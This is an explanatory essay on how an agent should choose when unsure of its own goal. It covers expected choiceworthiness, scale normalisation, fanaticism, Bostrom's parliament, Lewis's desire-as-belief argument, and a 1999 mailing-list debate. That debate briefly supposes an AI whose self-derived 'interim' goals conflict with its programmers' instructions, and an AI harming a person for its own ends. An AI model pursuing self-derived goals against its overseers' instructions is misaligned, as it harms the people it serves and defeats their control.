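# How an agent should act when it is unsure of its own goal

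## Why choosing means gives no answer when the goal is in doubt

Instrumental rationality is choosing suitable means to one's goals. A traveller who wants to be in Edinburgh by noon is instrumentally rational in taking a train that arrives at eleven. The philosopher John Broome imagines a hotel guest who wants to live and knows that the building is on fire and that the open window is the only way out, but who sits on the sill singing until the flames arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses this case to show that a person can fail at instrumental rationality without holding any false beliefs.

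Unlike the traveller and the guest, who both start with a goal, an agent under goal uncertainty starts with several candidates, any of which may be its own goal or the right one. It gives each candidate a probability, which evidence or reflection could change. People are in roughly this position when they do not know whether helping a friend or looking after their own interests matters more. Philosophers have mostly studied the problem as "moral uncertainty" and "value uncertainty". AI researchers have met it while trying to build systems that work out what people want.

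Much everyday doubt about goals is doubt about means, because most goals serve some further goal. A student unsure whether to aim for a law degree can ask what the degree is for. If it is for a secure income, the question becomes whether a law degree is a good way to get one. But a final goal is something a person pursues for its own sake, so a student who doubts a final goal has no further goal to appeal to.

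### What the expected utility formula takes for granted

Decision theorists put the choice of means into numbers. A utility function, written u, gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that serve the goal better. A credence is the probability an agent gives to a claim. The expected utility of an act a is then

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the agent's credence that o will come about if it does a. The agent works out this figure for every act open to it and takes the act with the highest. The version with probabilities conditional on the act is Richard Jeffrey's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, Leonard Savage's earlier version attaches the probabilities to states of the world that the agent cannot influence, a difference that does not matter here.

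Frank Jackson's example of a physician, Jill, illustrates the formula. Jill's patient has a minor skin complaint that a mild drug will relieve but not cure. There are also two strong drugs. One will cure the patient and the other will kill, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns +100 to a cure, +90 to partial relief and −100 to death. Each strong drug then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and the mild drug has 90. Jill should prescribe the mild drug, although she is certain that one of the strong drugs would do better.

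The same drugs and probabilities can lead to a different choice if the goal changes. Kant compared a doctor with a poisoner, each of whom needs the right means. A poisoner with Jill's information might put death at +100, a cure at −100 and partial relief at −90. The mild drug then has an expected value of −90 and the strong ones 0, so the poisoner should use a strong one. Both calculations are correct. The formula doesn't favour Jill's numbers over the poisoner's, because the user has to supply u before calculating. Many decision theorists think the theory should go no further than this. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, quotes the economist Maurice Allais, who held that consistency is the only test of whether ends are rational: "Ends are completely arbitrary."

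John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to recover u from an agent's preferences if they are orderly enough. Suppose an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If u is 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff, it must be 3/4 for Bangkok. But the method measures a goal the agent already has, and it requires the agent to be able to compare every pair of options, including lotteries. If the agent cannot say how Bangkok compares with the lottery, the method cannot assign Bangkok a value.

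The method also doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the scale. Scores of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would describe the same traveller equally well. This does no harm when there is only one goal, because the agent makes the same choices on either scale, but it becomes an obstacle when there are two.

### Unknown facts, unknown goals and unsettled goals

Savage's own example was a cook making an omelette, who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer, or throw it away. The cook is unsure only about the state of the egg, and knows how good or bad each result would be. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, point out that many economists have taken this as the model for all uncertainty, although nothing in Savage's set-up implies that the agent knows the utilities.

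In their counterexample, a person who does not know how fast or how safe the latest Porsche is lacks facts that a test report will supply. Someone else may know every specification of the Porsche and the rival Ferrari and still be unsure whether speed matters more than safety, which a test report cannot settle.

This second buyer may have a definite preference but not yet know what it is. A few weeks of driving could reveal it. In that case, the buyer has a goal but lacks a fact about himself or herself. An official who chooses a policy for people without knowing their preferences is in the same situation, except that the missing facts are about others.

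The agent may also have no existing goal to discover. Bradley and Drechsler imagine a person deciding whether to take up the violin or fencing. They argue that it is implausible that this person is trying to discover an existing taste, since the choice will shape the taste, as violinists and fencers learn to appreciate different skills. Goals can also conflict. *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making* describes a Swedish Social Democratic politician who wants to advance the party, the labour unions and a personal career, which call for three different utility functions. The politician may know all three goals perfectly well but has no ranking of them.

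These situations call for different remedies. The cook should check the egg. The car buyer with a hidden preference can treat each candidate goal as a hypothesis and gather evidence about it. For the would-be violinist, there is no existing fact that a credence of 0.6 in "my goal is music" could be right or wrong about, and the politician will learn nothing by investigating which of the three goals is the real one. Hermerén and colleagues insist that two people can agree on all the known facts and still be uncertain about their goals. People can also be uncertain about how much better one option is than another, as well as how the options rank. Someone may readily rank tea above coffee and coffee above wine, yet have no idea how much worse wine is than coffee, and that gap determines which gambles are worth taking.

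Bradley and Drechsler concede that mild doubt about value needs no new theory. A person unsure which of two goods is better may prefer a mix of both to only one of them, and a single utility function can represent that preference. The person then maximizes expected utility as before. But this works only for people who have already turned their doubt into one set of precise numbers, which Bradley and Drechsler think most people cannot do with questions of value. One reason, according to LSE's *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty* (2023), is that an agent may not have enough experience of an outcome to give it a definite value.

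### Where doubt about goals comes from

In *Intuitive supergoal uncertainty*, Justin Shovelain (2009) collected more than a dozen possible causes of the feeling that one's most fundamental goals, or "supergoals", are uncertain. Shovelain first modeled goal uncertainty as a set of possible goals, a weight on each, and a mechanism that can change the weights. The agent needs the weights to compare acts, and if nothing could change them, it would in effect have a single goal, the weighted sum of the possible goals.

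Several of Shovelain's causes are cases where a person has a goal but doesn't know what it is. People infer their goals from introspection and from their past actions, which often point to different goals. They discover some tastes only by trying things. Circumstances can also force people with very different goals to behave alike, so their behavior reveals little about what those goals are.

Other causes suggest that no single goal exists. People discount the future inconsistently and sometimes have circular preferences, and no simple utility function fits this behaviour. What they want also changes with age, status and parenthood. Experiments provide some support for these causes. In one that Kim reviews, most students chose a better-paid job over one with more holiday, but reversed that preference when the experimenters asked them to name the salary that would make two such jobs equally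 attractive.

A goal can also become unclear when the agent learns more about the world. In Shovelain's example, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible studies quantum mechanics and then doesn't know whether a paperclip in a superposition of states counts once or many times. Some of the doubt may be unfounded. Religion and social rules encourage people to expect an absolute standard for judging their final goals, but Shovelain thought such a standard was unlikely to exist, though conceivable.

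The LessWrong post *Value uncertainty* (2020) distinguishes four types of uncertainty by which values a person is unsure about. Present uncertainty concerns what someone values now. A man who keeps smoking may value cigarettes above extra years of life, or he may not know what smoking does. Informational uncertainty concerns what someone would value with better knowledge or more experience. For example, a person who avoids refried beans because of how they look would like them after one mouthful. Predictive uncertainty concerns future values, which may change for reasons other than learning more. People near the end of life, for instance, tend to care more about close friends and less about a wide circle. Idealised uncertainty concerns the values a person would reach after a full process of reflection, an idea the post describes as hard to specify.

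The types overlap, but they can lead to different acts. The man facing the beans now wants to leave them on the plate, but he would eat them if he were better informed. So before an agent assigns probabilities to its possible goals, it has to decide which type of goal it means, and it cannot settle that by collecting more data about the person.

The post distinguishes conflict between values from uncertainty about which values one holds. In its example, Dana cares both about maximizing welfare and about absolutely respecting people's rights. A friend who mistakes this conflict for uncertainty will urge Dana to discover which value she "really" holds, even though she holds both.

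### Two goals and three acts

This example uses invented scores to compare different answers. An agent has two candidate goals, G1 and G2, and can perform one of three acts, A, B or C. For a car buyer, G1 could be speed and G2 safety, with A as a sports car, B as a slow but very safe car, and C as a car that is fairly fast and fairly safe.

| Act | Score under G1 | Score under G2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
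| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

An agent sure of G1 picks A, and an agent sure of G2 picks B. C is second best either way. The agent could rule out any act that did worse than some other act under both goals, but the table contains no such act, because in every pair each act does better under one goal and worse under the other. Only an act that was best under both goals would settle the choice without further assumptions. If a fourth car scored 10 under both goals, the buyer could choose it without deciding how to weigh speed against safety.

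The reason for recommending Jill's mild drug doesn't apply to C, although both look like safe options that are never the best. Jill had a single goal, her patient's health, so she could compare 90 with 100 and −100 on one scale. The buyer has no such scale, because the table gives 6 points for speed and 6 for safety without fixing how much either is worth in terms of the other.

To get further, the agent needs weights for how much each goal counts. If the goal is definite but unknown, these can be credences. Dana is certain of both her values, so her weights would have to express something like how important each one feels to her. The agent also needs a common scale. Multiplying every G2 score by ten would not change the choices of an agent sure of G2, but it would change any total that adds G1 and G2 scores. If the agent hopes to learn which goal is right, it also needs a rule for what evidence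 to expect under each goal. Without one, it can't interpret what it observes, just as the smoker's cigarette supports different conclusions about his values depending on what one assumes he knows. Someone who supplies none of this should explain why they leave the matter open and offer some advice to the buyer, who still has to choose.

Philosophers and decision theorists have proposed five ways for an agent to choose when its goal is in doubt. It can score each act under every goal, weight each score by its credence in that goal, and take the act with the highest total. It can rely on its current preferences, or act on the possibility that some goal matters. It can try to establish by reasoning which ends are worth having. It can leave the conflict unresolved and choose among acts it cannot rank. Or it can treat the goal as something to learn and let evidence shift its credences before it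 commits itself.

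## Averaging over the possible goals

Suppose an asteroid has a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting Earth in twenty years and wiping out humanity, and a million-dollar device could deflect it. People should clearly build the device, even though they almost certainly won't need it. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, asks whether people should treat doubt about morality the same way. Someone who thinks killing animals for food is probably acceptable might still give up meat, because the killing would be a serious wrong if that view were mistaken.

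### Treating the goal as one more unknown

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, turn this idea into a rule. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons to choose an act according to a given moral theory, and they advise the agent to maximize its average across theories. Applied to goals, the expected choiceworthiness of an act a is

EC(a) = Σ P(G) · u_G(a)

where the sum runs over the candidate goals, P(G) is the agent's credence in goal G, and u_G(a) is the score of a under G. A car buyer with credence 0.5 in speed and 0.5 in safety gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 for the sports car A. The slow, safe car B also gets 5. The compromise car C gets 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6, so the buyer should choose C.

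MacAskill and colleagues object to the simpler rule of acting on whichever goal seems most likely, because its result depends on how finely one divides the theories. A person might have credence 0.6 in utilitarianism, on which the right act produces the most well-being, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under the simpler rule, this person should kill the one to save the ten. If the person then notices that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each 0.3, the theory that forbids killing becomes the most likely, so the person should not kill, although nothing relevant to the case has changed.

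Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman tried to repair the rule by counting two theories as one only if the agent is certain never to face a case where they disagree. This divides theories very finely. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is almost certain of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, but unsure how much extra weight to give. She gives 1% credence to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism and 2% to utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, so she has to follow it even where all 98 versions of prioritarianism imply that doing so is wrong.

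She could instead choose the act that is most likely to be right. That avoids the counting problem but ignores how much is at stake. In another of the book's cases, Susan has three ways of using a medicine and thinks there is a 50% chance that the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of the options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both. Susan can be certain that the third option is wrong, yet it seems the sensible choice, and she can reach it only by using a rule that weighs stakes as well as probabilities. The same is true of the buyer's compromise car.

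The main argument for averaging is that nobody has found a good reason to treat doubt about goals differently from doubt about facts. It makes sense to assign probabilities even to claims that are necessarily true or false, such as those of mathematics. Someone who hasn't worked out the 1,000th digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7. So moral theories can have probabilities too, even though a moral theory, if true, is necessarily true. People also often cannot tell which kind of doubt they have. A woman may be sure that she shouldn't eat a chicken if it is a person, but unsure whether it is one. She may not know whether she lacks facts about chickens or a view about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she would have to find out which she had before deciding whether to eat the chicken, which MacAskill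 and colleagues find bizarre. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, reject the argument and hold that moral uncertainty makes no difference to what a person ought to do.

The credences have to be reasonable. Sepielli points out that a Nazi's great confidence in a moral view does nothing to excuse acting on it. He thinks credences should reflect how well the considerations support a claim. For example, people often defend the ban on pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley by appealing to the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than merely foreseen harm. Evidence against the doctrine should somewhat raise the probability that pushing is right, but not to certainty, since the ban may have another basis.

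AI researchers have borrowed the averaging rule to combine a population's moral views into one goal for a machine, using the share of people who favour a theory as its credence. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, doubt that one credence per theory is enough. They imagine a small firefighting robot that can save either an unconscious patient or a hospital's stock of scarce insulin. The robot's estimate that the insulin will save more lives depends on an uncertain forecast about a military blockade, so they reduce the weight of utilitarianism for that act alone.

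When the weights differ between acts, an act can get the higher total even though every theory ranks it lower. Suppose one theory scores two acts at 10 and 9, and another scores them at 2 and 1. If the theories' weights are 0.1 and 0.9 for the first act, and 0.9 and 0.1 for the second, the first act totals 2.8 and the second 8.2. Szabo and Modgil accept such reversals and compare them to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. But the robot is unsure about the blockade, which is a question of fact. The ordinary formula already handles that kind of doubt through the probabilities of outcomes, without producing a reversal.

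### When doubt about the goal changes nothing

Now suppose the buyer can ask a question that will reveal which goal is right, without losing any points for asking. The buyer will then choose A if the answer is speed and B if it is safety, and score 10 either way. Without the question the best available score is 6, so the answer is worth 4 points. If asking did lose points, the buyer should still ask as long as the loss was less than 4.

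If there is no question to ask, the unsure buyer chooses exactly like someone certain of a single goal on which A is worth 5, B is worth 5 and C is worth 6. That goal is the mixture of speed and safety, the weighted sum from *Intuitive supergoal uncertainty*. Michael Cohen's post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* applies this result to the common intuition that an agent unsure of its utility function will act cautiously until it learns more. An agent that expects no future observation to shift its credences acts on the fixed mixture, however uncertain it is.

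The two agents behave differently once they can ask the question. An agent whose real goal is the mixture will give up nothing for the answer, because C is worth 6 to it whatever the answer is. An uncertain agent will give up as much as 4 units of utility. One reader of the post asked whether this behaviour requires a deeper goal of finding out one's goal, and another replied that it doesn't. The agent can imagine that one utility function has been drawn at random, with its credences as the odds, and that its whole plan will be scored on that function. The plan "ask, then buy the best car for the answer" scores 10 on either draw, and "buy C" scores 6, so averaging alone gives the agent a reason to ask.

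Cohen suggests using expected information gain to measure what matters, which is roughly how far the agent expects its present credences to fall short of its later ones. This needs a small correction, because credences can change without changing the choice. If the buyer's informant is right 80% of the time, then after hearing "speed" the buyer scores A at 8 and C at 6, so the answer is worth 2 points. If the informant is right only 55% of the time, A scores only 5.5 and the buyer takes C after either answer, so the answer is worth nothing even though it changes the buyer's credences. Caution therefore makes sense only if the agent expects to learn something that could change what it does.

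The effect also tends to fade. Cohen notes that an agent's expected gain goes to zero as it keeps acting and observing. An agent that has learned everything it expects to learn but still gives each goal a credence of 0.5 will settle on the compromise permanently.

### Putting speed and safety on one scale

These totals count a point of speed as equal to a point of safety. If the buyer keeps the same credences but scores speed from 0 to 30, which is just as legitimate, the totals become 15 for A, 5 for B and 12 for C, so the sports car wins.

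C is the best choice whenever a point of speed is worth between two thirds of a point and 1.5 points of safety. It ties with B at the lower rate and with A at the upper one. The buyer can therefore choose C without knowing the exact exchange rate between the two goals, but still needs some reason to think that the rate falls in that range.

Finding something that both goals treat alike may not be enough to fix the rate between them. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, but the value of saving one person can't serve as a common unit, because the resulting rate depends on whom one saves. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with Annie and Betty, who will each live nine more years if they get a drug. If both are 16, saving one of them is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to a utilitarian. To a prioritarian who takes the square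 root of years lived, it is worth √25 − √16 = 1, so the rate is 9 to 1. If both are 64, the utilitarian value is still 9, but the prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or a little over 0.5, so the rate nearly doubles.

When two theories have no common unit, an agent can still impose a common scale. Ted Lockhart proposed treating each theory's best available act as equally good, and each theory's worst as equally bad. For the buyer, this turns the 0-to-30 scale for speed back into a 0-to-10 scale, so C is again the best choice. Lockhart defended the rule as a way to make theories compete fairly. Sepielli answers that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly, and that Lockhart could as easily have equalized the values of the best and average acts across theories.

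MacAskill and colleagues keep the idea of an "equal say", but only for theories that have no true rate of exchange. They argue that each theory should get its equal say by having the same variance, which measures how widely its scores spread around their average. Suppose there are 100 cars. Under one goal, a single car scores 10 and the rest score 0. Under another, half score 10 and half score 0. Both sets of scores have the same range, so Lockhart's rule leaves them unchanged. But the second set is much more spread out, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5, against about 1 for the first. Dividing each set by its standard deviation makes the top score under the first goal count about five times as much relative to the scores under the second.

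Under both methods, adding an irrelevant option can change which option wins. Suppose we add a fourth car, D, that scores −90 for speed and 0 for safety, and that nobody would buy. D stretches the speed scale so far that the speed difference between A and B almost disappears, and the winner under either method changes from C to B. MacAskill and colleagues trace most of the objections to Lockhart's rule to this dependence on the available options, and consider fixing the scale over all possible decisions rather than just the current one. D would then no longer affect the result, but the agent would have to take account of every choice it could ever face.

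Sepielli's deeper complaint is that an imposed scale makes the right choice depend partly on the scaling method, which seems irrelevant to what one ought to do. He prefers to look for the comparison in what the agent already believes. He imagines a student who learns how factory farms work and comes to think that buying their meat might be as bad as cruelty to human beings. She concludes that buying the meat might be very bad, not that cruelty to human beings might be less bad than she had thought. Her two views already share a scale, since cruelty to human beings is equally wrong on both.

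Jennifer Rose Carr has proposed avoiding the problem by dropping theories. The agent would instead spread its credence over hypotheses about how valuable the options really are, all in the same unit, and average those. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that the agent still needs a justified way to arrive at these hypotheses. Aboodi's first character, Extani, can't decide whether to follow the philosopher Peter Singer or W. D. Ross on eating fish. In one version, Extani finds a utility function published by Singer and another in an old manuscript by Ross. He now has numbers to work with instead of theories, but he still doesn't know how a unit on Singer's scale compares with one on Ross's.

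Aboodi's second character, Inti, has conflicting intuitions about how much animal suffering matters. If it hardly matters compared with human concerns, she puts eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1, with neutral acts at 0. She then keeps the disappointment of missing the fish at −1 and judges that eating it would be worth −6 if animal and human suffering mattered equally. At even odds, eating the fish scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2.5 and avoiding it scores −1, so she avoids it. Inti can justify this comparison because she built both hypotheses around the same disappointment. The car buyer can do the same if the doubt is between the buyer's own conflicting feelings about speed and safety, but probably not if it comes from two motoring magazines with different rating systems.

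### Small credences in enormous stakes

Even when the goals share a scale, a very unlikely goal can dominate the average if it assigns extreme values. Suppose the buyer has read in a pamphlet that the fate of one's soul depends on driving a slow car. The buyer gives this a credence of 0.001, and if it is true, B is worth 1,000,000 and the other cars 0. B then gains 1,000 points, which outweighs any difference in speed and safety. The credence would have to fall to about one in a million before C could win again, and even lower if the pamphlet gave B a higher value. If that value were infinite, any credence above zero would be enough for B to win. Szabo and Modgil call an outcome fanatical when a theory with low credence has an outsized effect on the total.

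The asteroid case also involves a 1 in 1,000 chance, and there the small chance should determine the decision. One difference is that people already know roughly how bad extinction would be compared with losing a million dollars. The million points come only from the pamphlet, and the buyer cannot check them independently.

A person can sometimes put limits on the stakes. Singer has argued that failing to give a large share of one's income to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Giving is permissible even if he is wrong, but MacAskill and colleagues argue that there may also be some reason to spend the money on oneself, so whether a slight credence in Singer's view is enough to require giving depends on the stakes. Saving a life through charity costs about $3,200. They judge that it would be wrong to refuse to pay that much for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning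 child, which makes the stakes if Singer is right at least ten times those if he is wrong. A credence of 10% in his view is then enough to require giving. They are much less sure that refusing would be wrong if the chance were one in a hundred. If the stakes differ by less than a factor of a hundred, a credence below 1% may not be enough.

Equalizing the variance would also limit the pamphlet's influence. A goal's scores would have the same spread however many zeros its supporters added, so a goal with a credence of 0.001 would have very little influence. But the method would also limit the influence of a concern with truly high stakes, such as an asteroid. If a theory really did share a scale with its rivals and imply that far more was at stake, the method would discard that information, which is why MacAskill and colleagues reserve it for theories that cannot be compared.

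The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested replacing the average with an imagined parliament, in which each candidate goal has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what they decide. To prevent a goal with 51% of the seats from winning every time, the delegates negotiate as if a motion's chance of passing equalled its share of the votes. The pamphlet's goal would have one seat in a thousand. Its delegate could give way on every other matter in return for support on slow cars, but couldn't gain seats by claiming higher stakes.

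The mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining is one way to work out the result. Each side's gain from an option is how much better it does than if the talks failed, and the parties choose the option with the largest product of gains. If the buyer would get nothing without an agreement, the products for two equal parties are 10 × 0 = 0 for A, 0 for B and 6 × 6 = 36 for C. Tripling the speed scores raises the product for C to 108 and leaves the others at 0. C is still chosen, so the bargainers don't need an exchange rate.

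The delegates do need to know what happens if they fail to agree. If the buyer already owns a sports car like A and would keep it without a deal, the speed delegates have nothing to gain from any other car, and the buyer keeps A. So a parliament can favour whatever the agent is already doing. It can also neglect real but unlikely dangers. If people settled the asteroid question this way, the delegates who expected a collision would have one seat in a thousand and might well lose.

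An agent may be unsure whether to use the plain average, the equalized average or the parliament. It could look for a further rule to choose between them, and then doubt that rule too. Sepielli admits that this regress can be endless, and that an agent may have to act without guidance. He points out that doubt about how to handle factual risks leads to the same regress. He also thinks the rules will often agree on what to do, even if the agent never learns which is correct. In the original three-car example, all three rules favour C.

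### Lewis's argument against equating desire with belief

An agent that averages over goals wants each act exactly as much as it expects the act to be good. David Lewis argued that a simple version of this link between wanting and believing is incoherent. His example in *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999) is a philosophy department choosing between Neiss, your affable old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe hiring him would be good. Lewis, following Hume, held that only desires move people. He therefore thought you must also have a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, even though a belief seems to have moved you against all your desires.

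Lewis attacked the view that a rational person desires something to exactly the degree that they believe it would be good. In symbols, V(A) = P(A°), where V(A) is the strength of the desire that A be true, and A° is the claim that A would be good. Lewis also assumed that learning that A is true doesn't change how much you want it. Together, the view and the assumption imply P(A° | A) = P(A°), so finding out that Meane has the job must not affect your credence that hiring Meane would be good.

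Ordinary updating on evidence can break that equality. Suppose you give a probability of 1/4 to each of four possibilities: Meane gets the job and it is good, he gets it and it isn't good, he doesn't get it but it would have been good, and he doesn't get it and it wouldn't have been good. Your credence that hiring him would be good is 1/2, whether or not you suppose that he gets the job. Then a reliable colleague tells you that he gets the job, or hiring him would be good, or both. This rules out the last possibility and leaves the other three at 1/3 each. Your credence that hiring him would be good rises to 2/3, but on the supposition that he gets the job, it is still 1/2. Lewis concluded that the desire-as-belief view is incompatible with the standard way of updating on evidence, and he gave up the desire-as-belief view.

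Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replies that neither Lewis nor his opponents need the view that Lewis refuted. In his view, they should instead say that a rational person desires something to the degree of its expected goodness. If an act has an even chance of being good to degree 10 or to degree 0, a rational person desires it to degree 5. This is the same calculation as expected choiceworthiness, and Broome holds that it is consistent with decision theory.

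Another reply is that the colleague's report mixes a fact with a value. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) describes each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state. If the agent treats the two as independent, purely factual news, such as the test report on the Porsche, does not change its credences about value, and the contradiction does not arise.

Bradley and List think Lewis's assumption about learning loses its appeal if facts and values are correlated. Their example is an athlete who is good at the high jump and poor at sprinting, and so would prefer athletic merit to depend mostly on jumping. If the athlete learns that he or she will sprint well, that preference may reverse without any irrationality. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, go further and show that the assumption conflicts with Jeffrey's decision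 theory, which Lewis was using. In that theory, the desirability of a claim measures how welcome the news of its truth would be, so it shrinks as the claim becomes certain. If the claim's falsity has desirability −10 and a trivial truth has desirability 0, the claim has desirability 10 at probability 0.5 but only about 0.1 at probability 0.99.

The argument is still open. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, grants Lewis's assumption but argues that the error is to treat A° as a claim logically separate from A. On the other side, Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, proves that Broome's version also fails, except in trivial cases, when combined with three further conditions he considers reasonable. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, avoid such results by supposing that what is good for an agent depends partly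 on the agent's own state of mind.

Averaging is safest when the agent's credences about its goals don't depend on what it does. A car buyer with a hidden preference may be in that position, but the person choosing between the violin and fencing is not. If each choice brings a 0.9 chance of coming to value the chosen activity at 10, and otherwise a value of 0, both choices score 9, so even a correct calculation gives the person no reason to prefer one to the other.

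## Betting that some goal matters, or keeping to present preferences

An agent needs some candidate goals before it can average over them. In February 1999, two members of a transhumanist mailing list debated whether an agent with none could reason its way to a first goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was designing an AI and later became a leading writer on the dangers of AI, thought it could. Nick Bostrom disagreed, and thought that an agent that already has preferences should act on them.

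### An agent that starts with no goals

Yudkowsky (1999), in a message headed *Re: FAQ Additions*, considers a reasoner that starts with a blank slate. Either at least one goal has a nonzero value or every goal has a value of zero, and the reasoner doesn't know how likely each possibility is. If every goal has a value of zero, all its choices are equally good, so any reason to prefer one must come from the possibility that some goal has a nonzero value.

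Let p be the probability that some goal has value, and v(a) the value of act a if one does. The expected value of a is

p · v(a) + (1 − p) · 0 = p · v(a)

The acts therefore rank in the same order for every p above zero, so the agent can ignore how small p is. It can, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "act as if" some goal matters, even if it doesn't believe that one does.

The agent still doesn't know what G is, so Yudkowsky used general rules that apply to any goal, such as the rule that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it. An AI with this rule will value thinking about G even though nobody has given it a goal. He called goals derived this way "interim" goals. He expected them to arise even in an AI whose programmers had told it to make humans happy, and thought they could conflict with that instruction.

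Bostrom summed up the argument as "Nothing to lose, but you might have something to win." In his reply the next day, Bostrom (1999) objected that an agent which knows nothing about objective values cannot assume that looking for them is good. For all it knows, the search might lead to the worst possible outcome. Critics of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God because the possible reward is so large, similarly object that some other god might punish the bet.

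Suppose that, if some goal matters, searching for it does v units of good with probability q and v units of harm otherwise. The expected value of the search is then

p · [q · v − (1 − q) · v] = p · v · (2q − 1)

Yudkowsky is right that p doesn't affect whether this is positive, but q does. The search is worth 0.2pv at q = 0.6, nothing at q = 0.5, and −0.2pv at q = 0.4. If the possible harm were ten times the possible good, q would have to exceed 10/11, or about 0.91, for the search to have positive value.

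Total ignorance gives the agent no reason to put q above 0.5. The rule that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it would give the agent a reason, but that rule is already knowledge about which goals are likely. The rule also fails for some goals, such as keeping all minds away from questions of value. The agent's designers would also have to give it a way to recognise the right goal.

Bostrom's other reply concerns agents that do have preferences. He holds that an agent is rational if and only if it maximizes its expected utility, and that its present preferences determine its utility function. On this view, someone who has considered the long-term consequences and wants above all to spend life playing the video game Duke Nukem is rational to do so. If that person has no wish to discover objective values, looking for them would be irrational.

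### What happens if value is subjective

A month later, Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, argued that a goal can have value to one agent and to nobody else, so objective value and no value at all are not the only alternatives. If all value is of this kind, there are still particular things he should do, so the case in which nothing matters objectively doesn't cancel out of his decision. He imagined an AI that broke him down for spare parts. The AI might value the result and he might hate it, and both would be right. He would then have good reason not to support building an AI whose first task was to find the objective meaning of life.

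Within hours, Yudkowsky replied that he had already separated his system from objective morality. He wrote that the AI now assumed only that one option in any choice is "most correct", and that readers could add "to the AI" if they wished. This allows for subjective value, but it doesn't help an AI with no preferences work out which option is most correct to it. It also doesn't remove the possible conflict between the AI and Fabulich.

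By September 2000, Yudkowsky had come to think that programmers could give an AI default goals to follow if there turned out to be no "meaning of life". He had divided his own goals in the same way, with one set if morality is objective and another if it is subjective.

If the agent has default goals, the probability p that objective values exist no longer cancels out. Suppose searching for such values would gain 50 units if they exist and lose 1 unit by the default goals if they don't. The search's expected value is 50p − (1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 1/51, or about 2%. The agent therefore has to estimate p, which the original argument was designed to avoid.

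Yudkowsky had given up the search for objective values by 2008. He blamed his mistake on the "mind projection fallacy", in which a person takes a feature of their own thinking for a feature of the world. Right acts had seemed to him to have an indescribable rightness, and he had taken that rightness to be a fact like any other.

### The wager in moral philosophy

Moral philosophers have defended versions of the same bet. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argues that a person deciding how to act should reject any theory on which no act is better than another, however probable the theory is. For theories on which the choice matters only a little, Ross compares their probabilities and their "disparities". A theory's disparity is the value of the best option minus the average value of the others.

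Suppose the best option scores 10 under one theory and 3 under a rival, and the other options average 2 under both. The disparity, or gap between the best option's score and that average, is 8 for the first theory and 1 for the rival. If a person should act on the theory with the highest product of probability and disparity, the rival has to be more than eight times as probable as the first before they should act on it. Nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad, has a disparity of zero on this approach, so no probability is high enough to justify acting on it.

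MacAskill objected in 2013 that Ross's principle conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to circular preferences. He also raised a problem for averaging itself. If nihilism is true, acts have no value at all, rather than a value of zero, and a sum that includes an undefined term is undefined. Even a 1% credence in nihilism would then leave every act without an expected value. The same problem affects Yudkowsky's formula, which depends on the zero in (1 − p) · 0.

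One way to avoid this is to skip the arithmetic and reason that taking the bet is better if something matters and no worse if nothing does. Joe Carlsmith, in *Against the normative realist's wager* (2022), tests that reasoning with an imaginary angel called Martha. He argues against people who doubt that there are moral facts beyond the natural world but act as though there were, because they think that otherwise nothing matters.

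Suppose Martha knows whether there are facts about what matters. If there are, she will give you $100. If there aren't, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. Someone who has 1% credence in these facts, and is sure that nothing matters without them, should accept the deal. It is worth an expected dollar, because the 99% chance of the burning counts for nothing. Carlsmith thinks the deal is obviously bad.

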